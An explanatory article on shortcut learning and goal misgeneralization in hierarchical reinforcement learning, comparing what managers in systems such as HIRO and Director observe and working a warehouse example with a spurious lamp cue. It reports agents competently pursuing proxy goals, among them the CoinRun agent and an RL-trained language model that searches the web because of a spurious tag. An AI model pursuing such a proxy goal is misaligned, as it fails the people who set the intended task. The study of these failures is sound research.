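# Shortcut learning in high-level controllers trained on abstracted observations

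## What a high-level controller sees, chooses and is rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent into levels. The high-level controller, or manager, picks a subgoal or a skill, and the low-level controller, or worker, carries it out through small actions that move a robot's joints or a character in a game. Both controllers are functions, nowadays usually neural networks. An agent without this division is called flat and has one policy that maps observations directly to small actions.

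An early example comes from one of the first papers on such hierarchies, *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). Dayan and Hinton trained a stack of managers to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, and then moved the goal. The lower levels could still use what they had learned about getting around the maze. But the upper levels kept ordering searches in the old place, where the goal had been throughout training, and the system explored efficiently again only after it had "slowly" learned to stop.

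This is a mild case of shortcut learning. The managers received the agent's location and an order from above but did not observe the goal, so at first they had no better guide than the goal's old location. The flat learner that Dayan and Hinton ran for comparison also had to unlearn the old location, and after a slow start the hierarchy overtook it. The maze illustrates the mistake but gives no reason to think that hierarchy makes it more likely.

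Hierarchy might make shortcut learning more likely because of how people tend to build high-level controllers, or managers. A manager often decides from a compressed view of the world, receives reward rarely, and trains on a narrow set of tasks. Each of these might lead it to rely on cues that merely accompany the right choice. Testing this suspicion requires some definitions and a look at what managers in well-known systems receive, which differs from the usual picture.

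### Policies, options and subgoals

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. The actions in this basic model are primitive, such as a torque on a joint or one push of a joystick.

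An option groups a sequence of primitive actions into a single choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) follows the original 1999 work of Sutton and colleagues and defines an option as a triple $o = (\mathcal{I}_o, \pi_o, \beta_o)$. The set $\mathcal{I}_o$ contains the states in which the option is available, $\pi_o(a \mid s)$ is the policy that runs while the option is active, and $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching state $s$. The manager is a policy over options, $\Pi(o \mid s)$. It picks an option, waits until the option ends, and picks again, so its decisions fall at irregular intervals. Options can greatly reduce the number of decisions needed. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reaches the first key with a handful of high-level decisions instead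 of about 70 primitive actions.

The manager can also set a subgoal, which is a target state or an encoding of one, instead of choosing from a fixed set of skills. The worker takes the subgoal as an extra input and receives its own reward for bringing the state close to the target. In current robots the subgoal is often a phrase or a picture. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of π0.5, a robot model that predicts a subtask in words ("pick up the plate") and then generates the movements. It predicts subtasks less often than it generates movements.

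Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy, so hierarchy does not widen what an agent could in principle do. It can make learning easier, because long skills help an agent to explore, to trace a late reward back to the decision that earned it, and to reuse in one task what it learned in another. A hierarchy badly matched to the task slows learning or locks in inferior behaviour. Hierarchy therefore changes which solutions an agent finds easily, and so can change which shortcuts it learns.

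### The two-level loop

Most two-level systems are variations on one loop. Every $k$ steps, at $t = 0, k, 2k, \dots$, the manager receives some view of the state, $\phi(s_t)$, and picks

$$g_t \sim \pi_M(g \mid \phi(s_t)).$$

For the next $k$ steps the worker acts on the state and on that pick,

$$a_{t+i} \sim \pi_W(a \mid s_{t+i}, g_t), \qquad i = 0, \dots, k-1,$$

and at the end the manager gets credit for everything the environment paid out in the meantime,

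$$R^M_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r_{t+i}.$$

The function $\phi$ maps the state to what the manager observes. If it gives two different states the same description, it is a state abstraction. For example, it might keep "in the north-east quarter" and drop the exact square. If it drops nothing, the manager sees the full state.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example of this loop in HIRO, a system tested on simulated four-legged robots. Its subgoal $g$ is a desired change in the robot's position and posture. The worker's reward at each step is $-\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$, the negative distance between the target state set by the manager and the state the robot reaches. After every step, a fixed rule adjusts $g$ to keep the absolute target the same. *S3* (2026) still uses this division of labour, with a reward from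 the environment that typically comes only when the agent reaches its final goal.

This scheme rewards the worker according to a principle that Dayan and Hinton named reward hiding. A worker that reaches its subgoal gets its reward even if the manager was mistaken to set that subgoal, and a worker that misses it gets nothing even if the outcome happens to serve the manager's purpose. This lets the worker become skilled long before the manager has learned where the goal is. But it also gives the worker no incentive to depart from a bad subgoal, and a more skilled worker will reach that subgoal more reliably.

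### Determining features, cues and shortcuts

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot has to take a book from a shelf by pulling it out horizontally or vertically. The right motion depends on whether another book lies on top. The human demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often against one background colour. When tested against the white background that had mostly accompanied horizontal pulling, the robot succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even though a second book lay on top, and that book fell.

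The book on top is the determining feature, which means it determines the right choice both in training and afterwards. The background colour is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right choice in training but doesn't determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when the correlation no longer holds. In this example, the shortcut is "white background, so pull sideways". It is exposed by distinguishing episodes, in which the cue and the determining feature correspond to different choices. In any other episode, the shortcut and the proper rule produce the same behaviour, so a high score doesn't show which rule the policy uses. The policy relied on the background colour even though it was only partly correlated with the right choice in the demonstrations. The policy was flat and learned by imitation, but its error was in choosing between two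 whole manoeuvres, which is the kind of choice a manager makes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, turned the same split into a measurement. They write an input as $x = (x_c, a)$, with $x_c$ for the features that matter and $a$ for the spurious attribute, and they compare how often an agent picks an unsuitable tool $T_s$ with and without $a$ while $x_c$ stays fixed:

$$\Delta = \hat\pi(T_s \mid x_c, a) - \hat\pi(T_s \mid x_c).$$

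In one experiment, a language model with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter, was trained by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. In one run, every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. When the tag was later attached to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the share of searches rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, because the agent could usually ignore what the search returned. A test that scored only the final answers would have shown almost no effect. Such a test can also miss a manager's reliance on a cue when the worker, or luck, compensates for the manager's choice.

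### CoinRun, or how a flat agent learns to run right

The best-known shortcut in reinforcement learning comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which in every training level lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent had no manager, only an ordinary feedforward network that mapped pixels to game actions.

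Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places at test time. The agent still jumped and dodged well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Moving right had led to the coin in every training level, and it seems to have been easier to learn than getting the coin. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of training levels greatly reduces this problem.

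Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This differs from a failure in which the agent's skills do not carry over. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the agent's path $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is its probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is its probability under a mixture of policies that pursue none. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward at test time is low but, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

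*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a practical check for whether an agent is pursuing a proxy goal, using two mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese. The check first measures how well the agent does in levels where the proxy goal and the true goal coincide. It then scores the agent by the proxy goal, which was not used in training, in levels where the two goals differ. If both scores are high but the agent scores low on the true goal in the second set of levels, it is capable but pursuing the wrong goal. In a hierarchy, the worker needs checking too, since a manager may develop odd behavior to compensate for a worker that cannot carry out its commands. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises measuring the worker's skill separately before attributing a failure to the manager.

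Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to acquire real skills, since otherwise it memorises sequences of moves. And there must be a proxy that goes with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it later. Both are easily met, so which goal the agent ends up with depends mostly on what the network and the training algorithm find easy: a proxy may use simpler features than the intended goal, or it may offer feedback more often. Yang and colleagues saw something that fits the first precondition. Their tags produced the shortcut only for web search, which the agent had learned to use well, and hardly at all for the Python interpreter on mathematics problems, where it made little progress. (The wording of the tag mattered as well. Tags that suggested program code, attached to the well-learned factual questions, raised needless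 searching by 3.5 percentage points at most.)

In another of Langosco's games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys had no use. This flat policy had in effect learned a subgoal and kept pursuing it after it stopped being useful. An agent can therefore competently pursue the wrong intermediate target without a separate module that issues targets. A hierarchy makes the target explicit, as a vector or skill number that one network passes to another and that an experimenter can read or replace.

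### What managers actually receive

Dayan and Hinton's system fits the usual picture of a manager that sees the world coarsely while the worker sees it in detail. They designed it this way on a principle they called information hiding, which holds that a manager needs to know the state of the world only at the level of detail of its own choices. Later systems mostly dropped this principle. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) rebuilt Dayan and Hinton's idea of goal-setting with neural networks for Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. In *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017) taught simulated robots a set of movement skills, then froze them and trained a manager to select among them. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) introduced Director in *Deep Hierarchical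 Planning from Pixels*. Both of its levels learn inside a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a compact state and predicts how that state will change.

| System | Manager's input | Worker's input, besides the order | Manager's choice | Source of the manager's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal scheme (Dayan and Hinton) | Agent's location at a coarse grain, and the order from above | Location at a finer grain | A compass move to a neighbouring region, or "search here"; holds until the region changes | The level above, according to how well the manager met its order |
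| FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets and colleagues) | Encoding of the screen that both levels share, plus a longer memory | The same encoding, with its own memory | A direction in a learned state space, with a horizon of 10 steps | Environment reward alone |
| Stochastic-network skills (Florensa and colleagues) | Full state, including everything specific to the task | The robot's own state, without the task-specific part | One of a fixed number of frozen skills, for a set number of steps | Sparse task reward |
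| HIRO (Nachum and colleagues) | Full state | Full state | A desired change of state, every $c$ steps | Environment reward summed over those steps |
| Director (Hafner and colleagues) | World-model state of 1,024 numbers | The same 1,024 numbers | A code of eight symbols, every 8 steps | Task reward plus a bonus for novelty, summed over those steps |

The manager receives less information than the worker only in the first row. In HIRO and Director, the two receive the same information. In FeUdal Networks, the manager receives the same information as the worker but has a longer memory. In the system of Florensa and colleagues, the manager receives more, because the worker's skills are trained in an environment without task-specific sensors. Five systems are a small sample, but they show that a compressed view is a design choice. The definition of hierarchy does not require one either. Klissarov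 and colleagues define a flat agent as one without actions that extend over time, and they do not specify what flat or hierarchical agents observe.

These systems do compress information, but in places other than the manager's input. Director compresses the manager's output. Its manager receives 1,024 numbers but must express each goal as eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight, which a decoder turns back into a full target state. This allows about 16.8 million different goals, which is plenty for a maze, but the worker receives the same goal for any two targets that share a code. The basic loop also compresses information over time, because the manager observes nothing between its decisions. A cue that happens to be in view when the manager chooses a goal therefore affects the next $k$ steps. FeUdal Networks are an exception, because their manager issues a new direction at every step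 and the worker follows a pooled version of the latest ones.

Dayan and Hinton warned that a manager's problem can become insoluble when the manager receives only coarse states. The agent's future course depends on details that those states leave out, so the problem is no longer Markovian. This limitation is more serious than a tendency to learn shortcuts, because a manager whose input lacks the determining feature can do no better than rely on a cue, however well it learns.

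### Three conditions that also occur without a hierarchy

The suspicion about managers bundles together compressed input, delayed reward and narrow training tasks, and these come apart quite easily.

The CoinRun agent shows two of them in a flat policy. It received reward only for touching the coin at the end of a level, and its training levels varied in every respect except the coin's position. Its input was the game's own pixels, in which the coin was visible, so a shortcut can arise without a manager's coarse map. Flat policies can also work from compressed input. Hafner and colleagues built Director on the code of DreamerV2, a flat agent that also chooses actions from the compact state of a world model. In a newer case of narrow training, a single robot policy in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) responds to a familiar instruction by moving the arm to a familiar place, even though the object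 is now elsewhere and the policy still has the skills to reach it.

A hierarchy can also be free of all three. HIRO's manager received the full state. According to Hafner and colleagues' comparison of maze experiments, it also trained with goals placed at random across the maze and a dense reward, which reflected the distance to the goal at every step. It is hard to think of a spurious cue that would have survived such training. In Director's mazes, by contrast, the goal stayed in one place, reward came only while the robot touched it, and Hafner and colleagues gave the walls different colours so that the robot could find its bearings from a first-person camera. The subgoals that they decoded into pictures show the manager aiming first for a purple wall, then for the reward object, then for the brown wall behind it. The purple wall is a good landmark in that maze, but it would become a spurious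 cue if someone moved the goal. While the goal stays fixed, a manager can succeed either by looking for the object or by following a learned route along coloured walls, so its success doesn't show which it has learned to do.

HIRO and Director have nearly the same loop but differ widely in their exposure to shortcuts. This makes comparisons between hierarchical and flat agents harder to interpret. Hafner and colleagues report that Director solved mazes that flat agents could not, and *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of policy across several tasks. A difference in performance is evidence about shortcuts only if the test contains distinguishing episodes, and it is evidence for or against hierarchy itself only if both agents had the same view, reward and range of training tasks.

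## How compressing the observation can create or remove a shortcut

When a manager receives a compressed view, the effect on shortcuts depends on what the compression keeps. The function $\phi$ that produces the view is usually a neural network called an encoder, but a designer can also write it by hand. An encoder that loses or blurs the determining feature can leave a spurious cue as the best information the manager has. An encoder that loses the cue makes any rule based on it impossible. An encoder that keeps both allows the manager to learn either rule, but it changes how easily the manager's network can read each feature, and so which rule the manager is likely to learn.

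### A parcel, a lamp and two docks

In an invented numerical example of these cases, a manager in a warehouse has to send each parcel to the left or the right dock, and each dock is correct half the time. The parcel's label is the determining feature because it always determines the correct dock. A lamp that also points left or right is a spurious cue, and it agrees with the label in 95% of training episodes. The other 5% are distinguishing episodes.

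Suppose the encoder passes on the lamp exactly but gets the label wrong 10% of the time, with errors that are independent of the lamp's. Both signals are correct in 85.5% of training episodes (0.95 × 0.90) and both are wrong in 0.5%, so the manager should follow them whenever they agree. They disagree in the remaining 14%. Only the lamp is correct in 9.5% of all episodes (0.95 × 0.10), and only the encoded label is correct in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90), so when they disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 that the lamp is correct.

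So the best rule is always to follow the lamp, because it is right 95% of the time in training and the encoded label is right only 90% of the time. More training can't correct this, because the rule is already optimal for the input the manager gets. If the lamp later becomes random, accuracy falls to 50%, even though the manager still receives an encoded label that is correct 90% of the time.

The general condition is short. Let $p$ be the probability that the cue is correct in training, and $q$ the probability that the encoded determining feature is correct. With independent errors, the cue wins disagreements when

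$$p(1-q) > q(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > q,$$

since the term $pq$ cancels. A shortcut is optimal in training whenever the cue is more reliable than the determining feature as the encoder delivers it. Independence affects the odds but not this condition, because $p - q$ always equals the share of episodes in which only the cue is correct minus the share in which only the encoded feature is. (The argument does assume that left and right are symmetrical, and that $p + q > 1$, so that agreement between the signals is good evidence.)

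Compression affects this condition only by changing $q$. If it preserves the label perfectly, $q = 1$ and no imperfect cue can be more accurate. Otherwise, a small change in $q$ can switch which rule is best. With an encoder that gets 94% of labels right, the best rule follows the lamp and scores 95% in training but 50% once the lamp is random. With an encoder that gets 96% right, the best rule follows the label and scores 96% in both settings. The training scores for the two encoders differ by only one percentage point.

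| What the manager receives | Best rule in training | Score in training | Score with a random lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, and label with 10% hidden errors | Follow the lamp | 95% | 50% |
| Label with 10% hidden errors, no lamp | Follow the label | 90% | 90% |
| Lamp and exact label | Follow the label | 100% | 100% |
| Lamp, and label with unreadable cases marked | Follow the label if readable, otherwise the lamp | 99% | 90% |

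Dropping the lamp costs five points in training and gains forty afterwards. Anyone who selects encoders by training reward will therefore keep the lamp.

The bottom row of the table shows that the errors are harmful mostly because they are hidden. Suppose the encoder reads 80% of labels perfectly, can't read the other 20%, and marks the ones it can't read. A manager that guessed on the marked parcels would be right 90% of the time on average, the same as with hidden errors. But the manager can now use the lamp only for the marked parcels, so a random lamp does much less harm. The relevant $p$ and $q$ are those for the current parcel, given everything the encoder passes on.

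This calculation doesn't depend on levels or subgoals. A flat policy that chose a dock from the same two signals would have the same odds, the same optimal rule and the same drop in accuracy. A fair comparison must also give both agents the same number of readings. If a flat policy read the label three times, with independent errors, its best rule would be to follow the label when all three readings agreed and the lamp when they didn't. That rule scores about 98.6% in training and 86.4% with a random lamp. A manager that decides from a single reading lacks this protection, but it would gain it by storing three readings before deciding.

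When the encoder leaves the label intact, a manager that still follows the lamp scores 95% where 100% was possible, so it has failed to learn something that its reward favoured. CoinRun's flat agent failed in a similar way although the coin was visible in its pixels, and so does a Pong-playing agent that watches the opponent's paddle when the ball is visible. An encoder can make such failures more or less likely. If it stores the lamp as one large number and spreads the label over a hundred small ones, the manager will probably learn the lamp first, and after that only one episode in twenty gives it a reason to use the label. A better encoder or more distinguishing episodes could help in this case. When the encoder has blurred the label, more distinguishing episodes help only if they bring the cue's reliability below $q$.

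### Which abstractions are safe

A theory of state abstraction makes precise what an encoder may discard. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman published it in 2006, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate its main results. Most of the definitions use the quantity $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An abstraction preserves $Q^*$ if

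$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a) \text{ for every action } a.$$

A stricter kind of abstraction preserves the model of the world. It may merge two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. Looser kinds preserve only the best action, with or without its value. For each kind, the table gives one guarantee for planning, in which an agent knows the abstract problem and computes its best policy, and one for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates $Q^*$ from experience.

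| What the abstraction preserves | Is the best abstract policy also best in the full problem? | Does Q-learning on the abstract states yield an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The model (rewards and transitions) | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^*$ for every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle unless the agent gathers its experience with a fixed policy |
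| The best action alone | Not always | Not always |

Preserving the best action in each state isn't enough to guarantee a good policy. Two states can share a best action but differ in how much reward follows. Merging them blends their values, which can lead to wrong choices in earlier states. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world described by four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. An abstraction that preserves $Q^*$ keeps the colour and both coordinates, one that preserves the best action and its value keeps both coordinates, and one that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate. Planning with that single coordinate gives an inferior policy.

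In the dock example, an encoder that passes on the exact label and drops the lamp satisfies even the strictest definition, provided the lamp doesn't affect later parcels. An encoder that keeps only the lamp merges parcels bound for opposite docks, so it fails even the loosest definition, as does one that blurs the label. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relax the theory to allow merging situations that are nearly alike, with a bounded loss of reward. This does little for the blurred label, because two parcels with opposite labels may look nearly alike to a camera even though the values of sending them left are as far apart as they can be.

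These guarantees also cover every pair of states, however rarely the agent meets them, so they hold even though the lamp and the label disagree in only 5% of training episodes. Training can't ensure this for a learned encoder, because it tests the encoder only on the states in the data. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, define a full and a weaker version of the requirement. Their Markov representation, which corresponds to the model-preserving abstraction, must predict rewards and transitions correctly in all states. The weaker version must do so only in the states that a particular policy visits and for the actions it takes there. It never needs more variables than the full version and sometimes needs fewer. If the lamp had agreed with the label in every training episode, an encoder that kept only the lamp would have predicted every training reward perfectly.

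Walsh and colleagues face the same problem when they transfer an abstraction from old tasks to a new one. Their algorithm solves a set of source tasks, finds the features that matter in each, and keeps a feature for the new task if it mattered in any of them. The guarantees carry over when there are many source tasks, but they warn that the chosen features may not be sufficient when there are few or when the new task is unusual. If a warehouse's source tasks all involved a single dock, the label would not matter in any of them, so the algorithm would drop it.

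A hierarchy can also use safe abstractions. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives five conditions for combining them with MAXQ, a method that splits the value of a task among its subtasks, and proves that learning still converges. But a safe abstraction only ensures that a good rule is optimal. An encoder that discards nothing is safe by every definition in the table, yet it keeps the lamp. The results for Q-learning also assume a separate estimate for each abstract state and action. Neural networks share parameters across states, so a network that has learned to follow the lamp in nineteen episodes will tend to follow it in the twentieth.

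### Fewer inputs and less covariate shift

Withholding inputs from part of a hierarchy is a well-known way to make skills carry over to new tasks. Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much to withhold. Their agents have a manager and a worker, and alongside these a prior, a network that represents default behaviour learned on earlier tasks. In a new task the agent maximises

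$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r_t - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a \mid x_t, k) \,\|\, \pi_0(a \mid x_t)\big) \Big)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the history of observations and actions, $k$ identifies the task, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The agent therefore pays a price, set by $\alpha$, for departing from its default behaviour. In the hierarchical version the main comparison is between the manager's choice of skill and the choice that a high-level prior would make.

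Two theorems describe a trade-off in what the prior should receive. One concerns covariate shift, a change between training and use in how often a network meets each input. Let $p$ and $q$ now stand for the distributions of inputs in the old and the new tasks, and split the full input $b$ into a part $c$ that the network keeps and a part $d$ that it does without. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(b) \,\|\, q(b)) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(c) \,\|\, q(c)) + \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(d \mid c) \,\|\, q(d \mid c))\big].$$

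The last term can't be negative, so a network with fewer inputs never faces more covariate shift. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) applies a similar idea to a different problem, estimating how well one policy would do from data gathered with another. Two policies that take quite different paths through the full state space may look alike in a smaller space of relevant features, and this similarity makes the estimate more accurate.

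According to the other theorem, however, a network with more inputs can, on average, match the behaviour of a better-informed policy more closely. The prior therefore needs enough inputs to represent more than crude behaviour, but not so many that it learns behaviour tied to the details of the old tasks.

APES, a method from Salter and colleagues, learns the balance during training. The prior's input is the last 20 steps of history, and a learned mask multiplies each element by a number between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the mask's entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly, and this pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The mask can then leave out information the prior doesn't need for imitating the policy.

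Salter and colleagues tested it in two simulated worlds. In a maze with five corridors, the agent had to go to the end of certain corridors and back in a given order. It learned from 4,000 demonstrations that each covered two corridors, and the transfer tasks required two or four. In the other world, a robot arm had to stack blocks with lighter ones on heavier ones. It learned from 17,500 demonstrations with two blocks and then had to stack four. To make the comparison fair, they trained all the priors to imitate the same policy. They then froze the priors and the worker, and trained a new manager on each transfer task. The table gives average returns over seven runs.

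| Input to the high-level prior | Two corridors (maximum 1) | Four corridors (maximum 8) | Four blocks (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 steps, with learned mask (APES) | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
| Last 20 steps | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Last 10 steps | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Last step and current observation | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Current observation only | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| No prior | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

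Long histories and no history both hurt transfer badly. The failure with no history fits the second theorem. After training in the maze, the divergence between policy and prior was 0.81 when the prior received only the current observation, 0.22 with one more step and 0.11 with 20 steps. The priors with the longest histories therefore imitated the policy most closely but were among the worst at transfer. APES reached a divergence of 0.16 with a much sparser input.

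To test whether covariate shift caused the poor transfer, Salter and colleagues repeated the transfer tasks with a manager already trained on the old tasks instead of a fresh one. This reduces the shift because early behaviour in the new task resembles behaviour in the old ones. If shift was the problem, priors with more inputs should gain more. In the two-corridor task they did, with gains of 0.28, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.00 from the longest history to the shortest. With four blocks the gains, in the same order, were 0.84, 1.20, 0.22 and 0.00. With four corridors, where the agent received reward more often, there was no clear order. The evidence for covariate shift is decent but incomplete, because even after its gain of 0.28, the prior with the longest unmasked history reached only about 0.43 in the two-corridor task, which its demonstrations already covered. Salter and colleagues attribute the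 shortfall to the network that estimates returns, which learned from the new task alone and soon encouraged unfamiliar, inferior behaviour.

Salter and colleagues also point out that hierarchy has no effect on covariate shift, since the theorem depends on a network's inputs, not its level. Hierarchy did provide a richer prior. When they replaced the hierarchical prior that received one step of history with a flat one, the return fell from 0.80 to 0.06 with two corridors and from 6.33 to 4.42 with four. The flat prior couldn't represent several good options at a junction, and the agent often stood still there. Part of the drop came from comparing primitive actions instead of skills, since a hierarchical prior compared that way scored 0.75 with two corridors and 5.65 with four. They suggest that hierarchy may be unnecessary if a flat prior has another way to represent several options at once.

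These results concern covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs. A shortcut fails because of a change in how the inputs relate to the right choice, so a narrower view doesn't necessarily protect against it. In the docks example, a manager that receives only the lamp meets no covariate shift when the lamp becomes random, because the lamp points left half the time in either setting. Its score still drops from 95% to 50%. A manager that receives both the lamp and the encoded label meets a shift of about 0.29 (in natural-logarithm units), because the two signals now disagree more often, but it could do better by using the label. The theorem holds for both managers, but it can't be used to rank them by their exposure to shortcuts.

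The learned mask offers no general protection either. Training selects inputs by how well they help the prior to imitate behaviour on the old tasks. If a prior had to imitate someone who reads parcel labels, and the mask could let through only one signal, the mask would keep the lamp, because the lamp would match that person's choices 95% of the time and the encoded label only 90%. In the experiments, APES attended mostly to the agent's own recent actions. This makes sense in a corridor, because an agent that has been walking forwards should usually continue. That regularity also held in the new tasks, so the returns in the table don't show whether the agents would have coped without it.

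Managers call for further caution because the mask in APES covers the prior's input, while the manager that acts still receives the history and the task. A restricted prior can influence such a manager only through the penalty for departing from default behaviour. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) describes how this objective favours policies that depend little on information the prior doesn't receive, which may make them more robust when that information takes unfamiliar values. In the docks example, withholding the lamp from the prior would penalise the manager for following the lamp when it disagrees with the label, while withholding the label would penalise it for using the label.

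### What an encoder learns to keep

In a system like Director, the encoder that supplies the manager's input is trained as part of a world model. What it passes on is learned rather than chosen by hand, and the manager can use only the information that this training preserves. World models differ in their loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss may penalise errors in reconstructing the camera image, predicting reward, or predicting how the state will change.

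*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) connects such losses to types of abstraction. An encoder trained along with accurate estimates of $Q^*$ preserves $Q^*$. An encoder that allows correct prediction of the reward and of its own next output preserves the model. An encoder that also allows correct prediction of the next observation preserves still more. Each condition implies the ones before it, but not the reverse. If training succeeded completely, all three encoders would therefore keep the parcel's label, but they would treat the lamp differently. An encoder that can predict the image must keep whatever in the image is predictable from earlier views, which includes a steady lamp, while an encoder that preserves only $Q^*$ can drop the lamp.

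Real encoders have limited capacity and training stops before the loss reaches zero, so the features they keep depend on how heavily the loss weighs each one. Reconstruction weighs features by their effect on pixels, regardless of how much they matter for the task. DreamerV3, a widely used world model related to the one inside Director, combines an image loss with losses for the reward and for whether the episode continues, as *StarWM* (2026) describes. The image loss can easily dominate when the background is busy. *Segment to Focus* (2026) shows this with models that infer a code for the action between successive video frames. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, the model reproduced the background video, camera shake and random colour changes, so its action codes must have carried all of that. When the loss covered only the part of the image containing the agent, the model reproduced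 the agent sharply and blurred the rest.

*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) tests how the encoder's loss affects control. It compares three agents on three simulated movement tasks, with the same planner but a different encoder loss for each agent. One agent reconstructed the image. Another predicted the encoding of a future image, which Li calls momentum prediction. The third used a contrastive loss, which rewards an encoding for distinguishing the actual future from other images without reconstructing it. Against a plain background, all three performed about equally well. When coloured balls moved in the background, momentum prediction failed on every task, and reconstruction fell well behind on one. With natural video behind the robot, only the contrastive agent made much progress. Li suggests that momentum prediction fails because the encoder can satisfy its loss by encoding the distractions'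 movement. The experiment is small, with three runs per setting and an older kind of world model, but it fits the simple explanation that irrelevant detail crowds out what the agent needs.

However, the balls and videos were unrelated to the right action. Such tests show how an encoder can lose the feature that determines the right action, but they don't show what it does with a cue that correlates with reward. There is no obvious reason why a contrastive loss would make the encoder discard the lamp, because if each episode has its own lamp setting, the lamp helps distinguish one episode's future from another's.

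Reward prediction favors features that are relevant to reward, but a good cue is also relevant during training, so this objective may not prevent a shortcut. Suppose a model has to predict whether a given choice of dock will earn a reward of 1 or 0, and that each dock is chosen at random in the data. The model's average squared error is 0.25 with no information, 0.0475 with the lamp alone, and zero with the exact label. Learning the lamp therefore removes 81% of the error, and only the remaining 19% can drive the model to learn the label. If the label is in small print and the lamp is bright, training may well stop before the model learns to read the label. If the model does learn to read it, the lamp no longer improves the prediction, so the encoder can discard the lamp without increasing the loss. Training on the same loss can therefore remove either the cue or the determining feature,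 depending on which one the network finds first and how long it trains.

Ni and colleagues note that an encoder trained to predict its own next output can do so perfectly by giving every state the same description. Designers therefore add another requirement, such as predicting the reward. In a less extreme version of the problem, the encoder merges only some outcomes. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) considers two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that lead to physically different outcomes. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same description, a model that predicts the next description makes no error. But a second network that must infer the agent's action from the descriptions can't distinguish the two cases. Its best guess under squared error is the average $p a_1 + (1-p) a_2$, where $p$ is the share of cases with $a_1$. This leaves an error of $p(1-p)\lVert a_1 -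 a_2 \rVert^2$, which the encoder can avoid only by giving the outcomes different descriptions.

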